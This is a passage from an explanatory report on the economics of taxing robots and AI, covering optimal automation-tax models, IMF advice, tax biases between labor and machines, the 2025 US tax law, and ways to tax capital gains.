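The paper estimates that the American tax system after a 2017 reform already worked like a 1.8% robot tax, so 5.1% would be an increase of about three percentage points. Compared with the best possible income tax alone, adding the robot tax brings a small benefit to the population as a whole, equivalent to a 0.21% rise in everyone's consumption. Older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, while non-routine workers of the same generation lose about that much.

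Bill Gates wanted a robot tax to replace the tax revenue from lost wages. Rebelo and colleagues reject that argument because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. But the model is a weak test of whether governments will be short of money. As Bastani and colleagues point out, studies of robot taxes usually use a simple model of public spending. Rebelo and colleagues set public spending at a fixed fraction of consumption, so it does not grow when rising wages make nurses and teachers more expensive.

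A temporary tax also depends on a promise to end it, which later governments would want to break. In 2050 there will again be older routine workers who can't retrain and whom a robot tax would help. If young people expect the government to step in again, fewer of them will train for other work. In a version of the model where the number of routine workers follows a fixed path regardless of such incentives, the best tax is higher and fades only gradually.

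### How large the tax should be

Uwe Thuemmel studied the same problem with workers divided into routine, non-routine manual and non-routine cognitive groups. In an early version, Thuemmel (2018) found that the best robot tax for the United States is above zero but becomes negligible as robots get cheaper. The published version, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel 2023), instead finds that the best policy is to subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheaper.

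With three groups of workers, the right policy is less obvious. Routine workers often earn less than professionals but more than cleaners, so a robot tax that raises their pay narrows the gap with professionals but widens the gap with cleaners.

In both versions, taxing robots differently from other equipment brings almost no additional gain. Most of the gain from reforming the existing tax system comes from adjusting the income tax. Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?* reports that, for this reason, Thuemmel does not recommend a robot tax.

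Both of these models depend on assumptions about which tasks robots can do and how they combine with workers. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid most of those assumptions by starting from the measured effect of robots on pay. Their approximate formula is an average, taken across the income distribution, of four terms multiplied together:

Robot tax ≈ income tax rate on an extra dollar × pay relative to spending on robots × response of work to pay × effect of robots on pay gaps

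The last term matters because a robot tax helps only if robots make pay less equal. The income tax rate and the response of work to pay measure the harm the income tax already does by discouraging work, and therefore how much a government gains by relying on that tax a little less. The ratio of pay to spending on robots converts the effect on wages into a benefit per dollar spent on robots. If a few robots change the pay of many people, the tax on each robot should be higher.

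Costinot and Werning calculated a robot tax of 4.3% for the United States, or 3.8% to 6.4% under other assumptions. They used estimates of how industrial robots affected pay in local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, when there were only about 1.2 robots per thousand workers and total pay was 245 times the spending on robots. They also assumed that people work 0.5% more when their pay rises by 1%. The published version of the paper gives a lower range, from 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*. Werning told the university that they had started with everything that could potentially lead to a big tax.

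Their work also shows why more inequality doesn't have to mean a higher tax. In a simple version of their model, the best tax on robots falls as robots get cheaper, even though robots keep making pay less equal, because each additional robot adds less to inequality than the one before.

Governments may be unable to set the income tax they want, for example because the legislature is deadlocked. Costinot and Werning simulated an economy in which the income tax is stuck at 27%. A government that cared only about the poorest people would tax machines at about 126%, while one with no wish to redistribute would subsidize them at about 11% to undo part of the income tax. A deadlock could therefore justify a much higher robot tax, but such large interventions still achieve very little compared with reforming the income tax.

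### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

The taxes discussed so far reduce total output to share it more equally. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for slowing automation even if the government doesn't care about equality. In their model, displaced workers need time to find or train for another job, and they can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime.

Suppose delaying a machine by a year costs a firm $12,000 and lets a clerk keep $10,000 of pay. If the clerk can borrow at ordinary interest rates, the delay wastes $2,000. But a clerk who has no savings and expects to earn well after retraining might give up $1.50 of later income for each dollar now. The $10,000 is then worth $15,000 in later income to the clerk, who could repay the firm's $12,000 and still come out ahead. No bank will arrange that trade, and the firm ignores the clerk's shortage of cash when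 it decides how fast to automate.

A tax on automation causes some of this delay. In a version of the model fitted to American data, which includes unemployment benefits and a progressive income tax, the best tax rate starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to almost zero by year 25. It then takes 22 years instead of 16 to complete half of the automation. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.20%.

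Beraja and Zorzi compare the tax with paying displaced workers a wage supplement. The government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 to make them as well off as the tax does, or $20 billion for a million workers. This comparison helps the case for the tax, but the tax also lowers the incomes of other workers and later generations, a cost that does not appear in the government's budget.

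In a 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the welfare gain at 4%, twenty times the 0.20% in the published version. They still argue in the published version that firms automate too fast, but governments have much less reason to act on that argument if the lower figure is right.

### When competing firms automate too much

A firm may also automate work when the saving is hardly worth the disruption. The $98 machine in the last section's example saves the firm so little that a few weeks of unemployment would cancel the gain. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue against such marginal automation. Better machines for tasks already automated instead raise demand for the people who do the remaining tasks. This argument supports discouraging firms from automating further tasks, but not taxing all machinery.

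*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the harm AI automation does when the workers it replaces spend less. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but shares the loss of that worker's spending with its competitors.

In the paper's example, a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same task for $30, so automating saves the firm $70. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost pay through another job or benefits and is $70 worse off. The worker would have spent half of that $70, or $35, on the industry's products. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses $5 of those sales and its six competitors lose the other $30. The corrective tax equals the competitors' loss, $30 per automated task, so that the firm takes the whole $35 into account.

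In general, if N firms compete and each automated task destroys ℓ dollars of demand, the tax per task is:

Tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

Like the paper's charts, the table assumes that fitting AI into the easiest task costs almost nothing and fitting it into the hardest costs $100. The firms' combined profit would be highest if they automated 35% of tasks.

| Competing firms | Lost sales that fall on the automating firm | Tasks automated without a tax | Corrective tax per task |
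|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% | none |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | $17.50 |
| 7 | $5 | 65% | $30 |
| Very many | almost nothing | 70% | $35 |

A monopolist automates the right amount because it bears all of the sales lost to its layoffs. In a market with many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them. Firms do this even when they know it, because a firm that holds back still loses sales when its competitors lay off workers who are its customers. An agreement to hold back would collapse for the same reason.

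These taxes are far higher than those in the robot models. At $30 per task, the tax equals the price of the AI. The tax should last as long as displaced workers remain worse off. If retraining raised their recovered pay from $30 to $60, the lost demand would fall to $20 and the tax would shrink too. If their new jobs paid more than their old ones, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidize automation.

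Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also conclude that a tax on capital income would not slow automation, because a firm that pays 20% of its profit in tax still earns the most by automating just as much as before. A universal basic income would not slow it either, because it raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates. Either policy could still support displaced workers.

This conclusion depends on some strong simplifications. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profit on the industry's products. If they spend some, the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear. Firms also sell the same quantity of goods at lower prices after automating, so customers gain part of what owners lose. The paper measures welfare by adding up incomes in dollars, which leaves out that gain. The authors acknowledge that this measure understates the benefit when AI makes firms more productive.

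The model also covers a single industry. If people spend less on restaurant meals while AI companies spend more on construction, restaurants lose sales, but total spending may not fall. A central bank can respond to a general fall in spending by lowering interest rates. The paper does not estimate how much AI has reduced demand, and its numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The paper is a reason to watch consumer spending as firms automate, but not yet a basis for setting a tax.

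### Models that favor a subsidy or no tax

Industrial robots mostly replaced manual and routine workers. AI can also do the work of well-paid professionals, which can reverse the argument for a tax. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model manual and cognitive workers and assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual ones. As long as cognitive workers earn more, AI narrows the pay gap, and the best policy in their model is to subsidize AI and tax ordinary machines.

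The recommended policy reverses if AI pushes cognitive pay so low that office workers begin to consider manual jobs. AI then harms the group the government wants to help, so the government should tax AI and subsidize ordinary machines and manual work. A universal basic income doesn't change either result. Growiec and colleagues give no tax rate and no date for the reversal, though they think the condition could soon hold. Their model leaves out retraining because people can't change from one type of worker to the other. Growiec's co-author Klaus Prettner also co-wrote the earlier research that IMF staff cited as evidence that robot taxes are especially bad for growth.

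Another 2026 paper, Nakatani and Miyamoto's *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, finds no role for a robot tax in the long run. In their model, which is fitted to the American economy, the best rate for both a robot tax and a capital income tax is zero once the economy has fully adjusted to better automation, because either tax would reduce investment too much. If machines can easily replace unskilled workers, Nakatani and Miyamoto favor a higher consumption tax, with the money going to the workers who lose their jobs.

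Nakatani lists an IMF email address, but the paper gives only its authors' views. These conflict with both the April note's advice on capital income and the case for a robot tax. The paper also can't test the argument for a temporary tax, because it compares economies that have finished adjusting, and that argument is about the years before displaced workers have retired or found new jobs.

### From industrial robots to AI

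If a technology lowers the pay of people whom the government can't easily compensate, slowing it slightly may do more good than harm. This general argument applies to AI, but the tax rates apply less well because they depend on who loses, how quickly the technology gets cheaper and how much firms spend on it.

AI widens pay gaps, as robots did, if it mainly replaces call center staff and junior clerks, but it may narrow them if it mainly replaces well-paid lawyers and programmers. Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of Danish workers found almost no effect on earnings through 2024, and the Costinot–Werning formula gives a tax of zero when a technology doesn't change relative pay. The formula also gives a lower tax when firms spend more on the technology. If they spent ten times as much on AI as on robots, and 1% more AI changed relative pay as much as 1% more robots, the tax on AI would be a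 tenth as high.

The case for a tax also depends on the age of the workers affected. The tax in Rebelo and colleagues helps older workers who can't retrain, whereas the job losses in the American payroll data were among 22- to 25-year-olds. Young people can still train for other work, and in the model it is better to encourage them to do so than to protect the jobs they hoped for. Their situation fits Beraja and Zorzi's argument better, since few people in their early twenties have savings to live on while they retrain.

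If AI could do most kinds of work, training for a different job would no longer solve the problem, which would remove the reason for ending the tax after one generation. The version in which the number of routine workers follows a fixed path, and the tax fades gradually, would be a better guide. Even then, a tax on machines would stop helping once nobody did the work that the machines had taken over.

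As in the last section's example, falling prices weaken these taxes. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, a tax of 5% to 7% slows automation by years, but if the cost of an AI service halved every year, the same rate would delay a firm's purchase by only about a month.

None of these models solves the problem of deciding what to tax. Rebelo and colleagues define robots as anything that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine ones, so their tax falls on the right machines by definition. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect that payroll records and audits of what firms buy could give a workable measure, and they calculate that even an imprecise tax would do some good. But they assume that the tax costs nothing to run and that firms don't respond by moving work to another country.

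*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews research for and against robot taxes, including work by skeptics who find them hard to define, administer and justify. It also cites a study suggesting that South Korea's change to its tax break for automation could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. That change required no new legal category, so it provides little evidence of how well a new tax on AI would work.

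### Do these models contradict the IMF?

The April note's advice against blunt robot taxes is consistent with this research, almost none of which supports a permanent tax on all labor-replacing technology. Most of it supports a low, temporary tax on particular machines. The staff's 2024 paper is harder to reconcile with the research because it opposed any special tax on AI, although its own simulation favored a temporary tax in some cases. The disagreement is therefore less about economic theory than about whether a government could run such a tax well enough to make it worthwhile.

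The small estimated gains support the IMF staff's advice to avoid a general robot tax. In the two models that estimate the gain for the whole population, the best taxes are worth about 0.2% of consumption, or $120 a year for a household that spends $60,000. A tax would be worthwhile only if defining, reporting and auditing the taxed machines cost firms and tax offices less than that. Mistakes about which technology replaces workers would reduce the gain further, and taxing a technology that helps low-paid workers could turn it into a loss.

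For the people who lose their jobs, though, the benefit is several times larger than the average, and a government may care more about them than about everyone else. The case for a temporary tax is strongest where displacement is fast, workers have few savings and the government can't pay them enough support. The tax would then be an exception to the IMF's advice but wouldn't overturn it, since the staff's preferred remedies depend on benefits reaching the people who need them.

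Other research on automation supports different ways to redistribute. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Henrik Kleven and Owen Zidar in which automation justifies more progressive taxes on labor. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer model what workers would choose. A majority votes to tax capital more heavily than labor in the long run and spend the money on a partial basic income for workers. That policy is closer to the staff's advice than a robot tax is, but the staff did not propose such a payment or call for taxing capital more heavily than labor.

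Only the lost-customer model clearly contradicts the IMF staff. If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right, firms would still automate too much under stronger taxes on capital income, and correcting this would take a large automation tax in every competitive industry where displaced workers stay poorer. Such a tax could come close to the general robot tax the staff reject. The need for it depends on whether displaced workers cut their spending by more than owners, customers and other industries raise theirs.

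## Do tax codes already favor machines over workers?

In some countries, machines already have a tax advantage that a robot tax of a few percent would only partly offset. The United States taxes a typical worker's pay at about 25% and the return on new equipment at roughly 5%. Many poorer countries favor machines less, and some discourage firms from buying them. Georgieva's advice that taxes should not excessively favor or impede automation therefore calls for different changes in different countries, and those changes also depend on what a finance ministry means by a neutral tax.

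### Two kinds of neutrality

Expensing makes a tax neutral toward investment, meaning that firms make the same investments they would have made without it. Suppose a company pays 21% corporate tax and spends $100 on a machine that brings in $108 a year later and then wears out. Deducting the full $100 immediately saves $21 in tax, so the company puts up $79 of its own money. A year later it pays $22.68 in tax on the $108 and keeps $85.32. That is an 8% return on its $79, the same return it would have earned without the tax.

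The government has in effect paid for 21% of the machine and taken 21% of the proceeds. If the ordinary return on investment is 8%, the government gains nothing by waiting a year for its money. It gains only when a machine earns more than 8%, so the tax falls on economic rent.

Taxes can also be judged by whether they are neutral between a worker and a machine. If taxes take 30% of labor cost, a firm has to spend about $143 for a worker to take home $100. If the firm can deduct the full price of a machine immediately, a $100 machine costs it only $100. The firm therefore saves money by choosing a machine even if it uses up to 43% more resources than the worker's time is worth to the worker.

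These two goals conflict. A government could tax machines at 30% too, but firms would then drop some worthwhile investments. It could stop taxing work, but labor is the largest tax base in most rich countries. VAT doesn't solve the problem, because a firm can deduct the VAT it pays on machines but gets no deduction for wages.

The harm from this imbalance depends on what happens to the worker. Suppose the machine costs $120, so the firm saves $23. If the worker moves to a similar job, the new employer also pays $143 for output worth the same amount, and the economy gains $23. If the worker stops working and values the free time at $100, the firm still saves $23, but the government loses $43 in tax, leaving the country $20 worse off. Taxes on labor do harm mainly by keeping people out of work, so the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem allows them but rules out taxes on firms' machines.

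The 43% figure also overstates the gap for a machine built domestically, because its price includes tax on the wages of the people who made it. When a firm imports a machine or rents AI from abroad, another government collects that tax.

### What the United States charges on each

The best-known estimates come from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which puts the effective tax rate on American labor at 25.5%. Most of this is a 15.3% payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10% for people below the top 5% of earners. The paper uses that group because automation had mostly threatened middle-paying jobs, which may not be true of AI. The rate rises to 33.5% if it includes the benefits people lose when they take a job.

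The estimated effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after a 2017 tax reform. More generous deductions explain about half of the decline before the reform.

The rate can be far below the 21% corporate rate because expensing cancels the corporate tax on a machine that only just pays for itself. The remaining tax is on shareholders' dividends and capital gains, and many shareholders don't pay it. American households directly owned only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, down from 58% in 1981, and the paper assumes that funds and tax-free accounts hold the rest. A company that borrows to buy the machine can also deduct the interest. If its lenders pay less tax on that interest than the company saves, the effective rate falls below zero, which means the government is subsidizing the machine.

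Popular accounts often make the contrast starker than the paper does. Sara Brown of the MIT Sloan School of Management, describing a later brief by the same economists, gives tax rates of 25% on labor and 5% on capital in the 2000s and 2010s. In the paper, the rate on equipment and software is 5% only after the 2017 reform.

Comparing the two rates directly is also misleading, because the tax on capital applies only to the return, not to the whole cost of using a machine. Suppose a $1,000 machine loses 14% of its value each year, about the paper's average for equipment, and investors want 4% after tax. Without tax, the machine has to earn $180 a year, $140 to cover wear and $40 for investors. The table shows how much different tax rates add to that $180.

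| | Effective tax rate | Yearly cost to the firm | Increase due to tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, 2000 | 20% | $190 | 6% |
| Machine, 2010s | 10% | $184 | 2% |
| Machine, after the 2017 reform | 5% | $182 | 1% |
| Machine, at the same rate as labor | 25.5% | $194 | 8% |
| Worker who takes home $180 | 25.5% | $242 | 34% |

Even with equal tax rates, the tax would add four times as much to the worker's cost as to the machine's. But the table suggests that tax cuts have contributed only modestly to automation. The fall in the rate from 20% to 5% made the machine only about 4% cheaper to use, a small change compared with the recent fall in AI prices.

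### The proposed reform and its critics

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best American tax system would tax capital at 26.65% and labor at 18.22%, whereas the current system taxes labor more heavily. The labor rate is lower in their model because unemployment and other flaws in the job market already keep employment too low. The change would raise employment by 4.02% and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. The overall gain in well-being would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% of consumption, partly because people would give up free time to work more.

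With taxes set this way, the government would have no reason to tax automation separately. If Congress leaves existing rates alone, the best automation tax in the model is 10.15%, which would lead firms to automate a task only when doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. Employment would then rise by 1.14%. Combining a 12.9% automation tax with a slightly lower tax on capital would raise employment by 1.59%, because it would discourage automation that saves little without discouraging the use of machinery in general.

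Such a tax would be as hard to define as any other robot tax. According to Brookings, which published the paper, the economists focused on the simpler remedy of scaling back the rule that lets firms deduct much of an investment at once. This change would be easy to administer, but it would also raise the cost of machines that help workers, which their own model is meant to avoid.

Much of the dispute is about how strongly investors and workers respond to taxes. BloombergQuint explains that the usual argument for taxing capital lightly is that investors respond strongly and workers don't. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the two respond about equally. They assume that the supply of capital grows by 0.65% when investors keep 1% more of their return, based partly on studies of wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia. Their conclusion that the tax code is biased against labor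 still holds if the response is 1%, but not if it is unlimited, as many theoretical models assume. The evidence on the size of the response is thin.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, objects that the argument ignores what else workers can do when a machine takes over a task. If a store installs self-checkout and its cashiers start filling online orders, the store produces more with the same staff. ITIF (2020) disputed the comparison of tax rates and warned that heavier taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth.

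Some of the evidence that Acemoglu and colleagues cite also supports their critics. A 2020 study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties whose industries benefited more from faster deductions with counties whose industries benefited less. In the counties that benefited more, investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2%, while wages didn't change. Some of those jobs may have moved from other counties, so the national effect may be smaller. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these deductions mainly destroy jobs.

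The 25.5% rate on labor may also be too high, because it counts the whole payroll tax as a loss to workers even though paying Social Security tax entitles them to a larger pension.

### The 2025 tax law

When IMF staff wrote about AI and taxes in 2024, the United States was phasing out expensing. Companies could deduct 80% of the price of equipment at once in 2023 and 60% in 2024, and the share was due to reach zero in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently restored the full deduction for most equipment and off-the-shelf software bought after January 19, 2025. It also lets manufacturers expense some new factory buildings for a few years. The effective tax rate on equipment, calculated by the method of Acemoglu and colleagues, should be back near 5%. The law also reduces income tax for some workers through deductions for tips and overtime pay, but these deductions expire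 after 2028.

The law also changed how companies deduct research costs. Since 2022, they had to spread the deduction for these costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad. A start-up with $1 million in sales and $1 million in American developers' salaries could deduct only $100,000 of those salaries in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in tax despite making no profit. The new law lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately but keeps the 15-year rule for foreign research. American developers' salaries are now treated like other employees' wages again, which companies had always deducted immediately. The change therefore favors hiring American developers, even if the software they write replaces other workers.

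Expensing helps companies that use AI less directly than it helps those that buy factory robots. A company that rents an AI service deducts the fee in the year it pays, just as it deducts wages, and this was already true before 2025. The data center's owner benefits from expensing the servers and passes the savings on to customers only if competition forces it to. The renter's main tax advantage is that it owes no payroll tax on the AI.

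### Rich countries and poorer ones

A 2024 paper by Brollo and colleagues compared how 85 economies taxed an extra investment in software, computer hardware and buildings. It used buildings as the benchmark because offices and factories tend to make workers more productive. Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong tended to tax software and hardware less than buildings, which encourages automation. Most other economies, especially developing ones, taxed software and hardware more. In the staff's view, this second group already has something close to an automation tax.

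However, the staff compared taxes on software with taxes on buildings, not taxes on labor. If a country taxes buildings at 20%, software at 25% and labor at 35%, its tax code favors buildings over software but still favors software over workers.

The same paper also gives average tax rates on labor and capital income, which allow a more direct comparison. In advanced economies, the two rates were similar in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on labor was almost 10 percentage points higher. Emerging and developing economies generally tax capital income more than labor income, because their income tax reaches fewer workers and they depend more on corporate tax. Both measures therefore suggest that tax systems favor machines in rich countries and workers in poorer ones, although individual countries differ widely.

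The staff consider a tax bias for or against machines harmful. Favoring machines would do the most harm if AI displaced many workers quickly, and discouraging them if disruption stayed mild and countries missed out on productivity gains. Georgieva's later warning against both favoring and impeding automation follows the same reasoning.

The staff also estimated that changes in corporate and personal income tax rates between 2005 and 2018 together lowered the labor share by about 0.6 percentage points. Over that period, the average corporate tax rate in 32 advanced economies fell from 27.7% to 23.9%, and the average top rate of personal income tax rose from 41.9% to 43.7%. The statistical link between corporate tax and the labor share is weak, and statutory rates don't reflect more generous deductions, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

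Recent reforms may be widening the gap. The OECD's *Tax Policy Reforms 2026* (2026) reviews measures that governments introduced or announced in 2025. Across 92 jurisdictions, governments offered incentives for investment but did relatively little to raise revenue, according to *OECD finds tax reforms favor investment while budget pressures grow* (Nordqvist, 2026). DevelopmentAid's *Governments advance tax reforms in 2025 as fiscal pressures mount* reports that several countries raised social security contributions or applied them to more income. They did so to pay for pensions and health care, but higher contributions also make workers more expensive relative to machines. Some governments also raised top income tax rates or changed how they tax capital income.

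### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In 2017 South Korea gave companies a tax credit worth 3% to 7% of what they spent on equipment that raised productivity, including automated production lines. The smallest companies got the highest rate. In August, President Moon Jae-in's government proposed extending the credit beyond the end of the year but cutting it by two percentage points for larger companies. The Korea Times described the plan as a first step toward a robot tax, and The Telegraph in London called it the world's first robot tax.

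For the largest companies, the credit fell from 3% to 1%. Equipment priced at 1 billion won now cost such a manufacturer 990 million after the credit instead of 970 million, about 2% more. A small robot tax would have raised the price by a similar amount, but the government was still subsidizing the equipment, at a lower rate.

In 2019, with investment weak, South Korea temporarily raised the credit again, and in 2021 it folded the credit into a general one for business investment. In 2025 lawmakers added AI to a list of strategic technologies that qualify for much larger credits. The country had 710 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017, already among the highest rates in the world, and 1,012 in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A 2% change in price was unlikely to stop Korean manufacturers from automating, though these figures don't show what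 would have happened without the cut.

### The IMF's case for deducting investment at once

The IMF's October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* makes a case for immediate deductions, which some economists want to limit. Lawder reports that typical corporate taxes raise the cost of capital by 15% to 20% on average, partly because firms can't fully recover the cost of their investments through deductions. If investors want a 5% return, a project then has to earn between 5.75% and 6%, so a company would reject a project earning 5.5% that it would have accepted without the tax.

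Immediate deduction removes this obstacle, so the IMF expects it to raise the long-run capital stock by roughly 6% to 8% and output by about a third as much.

We can learn little about automation from these estimates. A standard economic model predicts the same ratio between output and capital as they do if employment stays the same and capital earns a third of national income. In that model, more capital raises wages and nobody loses a job for long. If much of the new capital were software that replaced workers, output might still grow, but the workers' share of it could shrink.

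In *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026), the IMF presented the *Fiscal Monitor* mainly as a warning about rising debt, higher interest rates and persistent spending pressures. Lawder's list of the *Fiscal Monitor*'s findings on tax design doesn't mention AI, but it includes a warning that badly designed employment taxes can discourage people from joining the workforce. Those taxes are the other half of the tax imbalance between workers and machines.

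Whether the advice fits Georgieva's standard depends on which kind of neutrality she means. Immediate deduction is neutral toward investment, and she also wants governments to modernize their tax systems to reduce distortions. But a country that adopted immediate deduction and still taxed work at 30% would favor machines over workers more than before, especially if it raised payroll taxes to replace the lost revenue. In a developing country that now taxes software heavily, the same reform would mostly remove an obstacle to automation.

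The April note's proposal to tax individuals' capital income more heavily would offset part of machines' tax advantage in rich countries. When a company can deduct the full cost of a machine immediately and pays for it with shareholders' money, the only tax left on an ordinary return is the one the shareholders pay. But even taxing that income at the same rate as labor would add only about 8% to the yearly cost of a machine, as the table shows.

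To narrow the gap much further, governments would have to tax work less and raise the money elsewhere. The *Fiscal Monitor* suggests better tax offices as one source. Countries at the 67th percentile of tax office strength collect 1.7% of GDP more than countries at the 33rd. The difference is about a fifth of what the average OECD country raises from social security contributions, but most of the countries with the most to gain from better tax offices don't tax work heavily.

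## How would heavier taxes on personal capital income work?

Instead of a robot tax, IMF staff suggest that governments collect more tax on their residents' dividends, interest and capital gains. The April note gives this advice in half a sentence, but IMF staff had already worked out much of the design in two 2024 papers. In *How to Tax Wealth*, Hebous, Klemm and colleagues (2024) advised governments to fix their taxes on capital income, above all on capital gains, rather than introduce a yearly wealth tax. Brollo and colleagues (2024) recommended taxing capital income at a similar rate to labor income.

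### Taxing owners where they live

Suppose a Polish engineer owns shares in an American company that sells AI services in Poland but reports no profit there. Poland can't tax the company's profit, but it taxes the engineer's dividends and capital gains at 19%. If the shares pay a $200 dividend, the United States withholds 15%, or $30, under its tax treaty with Poland. Poland's tax on the dividend is $38, but it gives credit for the $30, so it collects $8. If the engineer sells the shares for a $1,000 gain, the United States normally takes nothing and Poland collects $190.

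Shareholders in fast-growing technology companies make money mostly from rising share prices, so a government that wants part of the AI profits earned abroad depends mainly on its capital gains tax. The government gets that money only if its residents hold the shares.

A tax on local owners should also deter less local investment than a higher corporate tax. Suppose investors around the world want a return of 6%. If a country taxes the whole return on a project at 25%, the project has to earn 8% to leave them with 6%. If the country instead taxes its residents' capital income at 25%, residents keep 4.5% whether they invest at home or abroad, and foreigners will still finance a local project that earns 6%. The argument is weaker for family firms and start-ups that can't raise money from foreigners, because their local owners' taxes affect how much they can invest.

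The evidence mostly supports this reasoning. In 2003 the United States cut its top tax rate on dividends from 38.6% to 15%. The economist Danny Yagan compared companies whose shareholders benefited with similar companies whose owners paid no dividend tax, and found no difference in investment or employees' pay. In 2013 France roughly tripled the dividend tax rate for many owner-managers. Charles Boissel and Adrien Matray found that the affected companies paid out less in dividends and invested more. By contrast, Hebous and colleagues cite research from Canada and Germany in which investment fell by about 1% when taxes or other costs made capital 1% more expensive for companies.

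Heavier taxes on capital income would fall mostly on the rich. In the European countries that Brollo and colleagues examined, the top 10% of labor income earners received between 20% and 30% of all labor income, while the top 10% of capital income earners received between 60% and 95% of all capital income.

The gap of almost 10 percentage points between average tax rates on labor and capital in advanced economies opened for different reasons in different countries. In the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and Canada, the rate on capital fell significantly. In France and Italy it was more stable, and the gap grew mainly because taxes on labor rose.

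The richest people often pay tax at rates well below those set in law. Hebous and colleagues cite an estimate by Yagan that the top 400 American families paid an average rate of 9.4%. In Britain, about a quarter of people with remuneration of at least £3 million a year paid around 12%, 35 percentage points below the headline rate on employment income. Raising the headline rate would do little to increase what either group pays unless governments also changed what they count as income and when they tax it.

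### The advantage of paying later

Most countries tax a capital gain only when the owner sells. Until then the gain is unrealized, and the owner earns a return on money that would otherwise have gone to the government. The table shows the effect on $100 invested for 30 years at 7% a year, with a 25% tax rate.

| When the government taxes the gain | Total tax paid | Left after 30 years | Yearly return after tax | Effective tax rate |
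|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | $121 | $464 | 5.25% | 25% |
| At sale | $165 | $596 | 6.13% | 12% |
| Never | none | $761 | 7% | none |

Deferring the tax until sale cuts the effective rate in half. The investor pays more in total than under an annual tax, but pays it all in the last year. A government that collected the tax every year and earned 7% on it would have $297 by the end instead of $165.

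In the United States, many gains fall into the last row. When someone dies, the heirs can treat the shares as if they had bought them at that day's price, a rule known as stepped-up basis. If a founder's shares have risen from almost nothing to $500 million when the founder dies, and the heirs sell them the next day, nobody ever pays income tax on the gain. The estate may owe estate tax, but that tax applies only to assets above $15 million per person and would be due however the wealth was acquired. Equitable Growth's *Is Taxing Wealth Possible?* identifies unlimited deferral combined with stepped-up basis as the main reason the American tax system takes a smaller share from people at the very top.

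Owners who need cash can borrow against their shares, since a loan is not income. As long as the shares gain value faster than the loan builds up interest, borrowing is cheaper than selling and paying the tax.

These rules also discourage people from moving their money to better investments, an effect economists call lock-in. Suppose an 80-year-old American holds the $761 of shares and expects to leave them to her children in ten years. If she keeps them and they continue to earn 7% a year, her children inherit $1,497 free of income tax. If she sells and pays tax at the 25% rate, she has $596 to reinvest, and the new investment would have to earn 9.7% a year to leave her children as much. Lock-in could keep money in old companies when newer ones have better projects.

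### Ways to tax unrealized gains

The most direct remedy is to tax gains every year, whether or not the asset has been sold. This works for listed shares, which have a public price. It is harder for a start-up, which may have no reliable valuation and whose founder may be rich on paper but have no cash to pay the tax. Revenue would also rise and fall with the stock market. Georgieva warned in October that disappointing results from AI developers could push down share prices. After a large fall, many investors would have paid tax on gains that no longer existed, and the government would have to refund them or let them subtract the losses from later gains.

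A government can instead tax the gain when the asset is sold, at a rate that rises with the time the owner has held it. In the example, a tax of $297, or 45% of the gain, would leave the investor with $464 after 30 years. After ten years, the rate would be 31%. One option in the Hamilton Project's *Taxing Wealth*, for Americans with more than $16.5 million in assets, applies this method to assets without a market price and yearly taxation to the rest. The Roosevelt Institute's *How to Tax the Ultrarich* (2026) discusses a similar idea, which treats deferred tax as a debt to the government. It also discusses taxing people when they borrow against their gains.

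In *Taxing capital, but right* (2025), the economist Florian Scheuer defends taxing gains only when assets are sold. A share can double in price because the company will pay larger dividends or because interest rates have fallen. If interest rates are the reason, an owner who never sells receives the same dividends as before, and only people who sell are better off. Scheuer therefore recommends taxing realized gains only on net sales, so that someone who sells one share to buy another of equal value owes nothing yet. He would also reform stepped-up basis, which would reduce lock-in. His argument is weaker for owners who can borrow cheaply against a higher share price, because they benefit without selling.

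A yearly wealth tax would also remove lock-in, because owners owe it whether or not they sell. Schjelderup and Zoutman show this in a model in *Wealth Taxation*. Hebous and colleagues still prefer taxing returns. A 1% wealth tax takes half of a saver's 2% return but only a twelfth of an investor's 12% return. A 25% income tax takes a quarter of both, so it collects more from people who earn economic rent.

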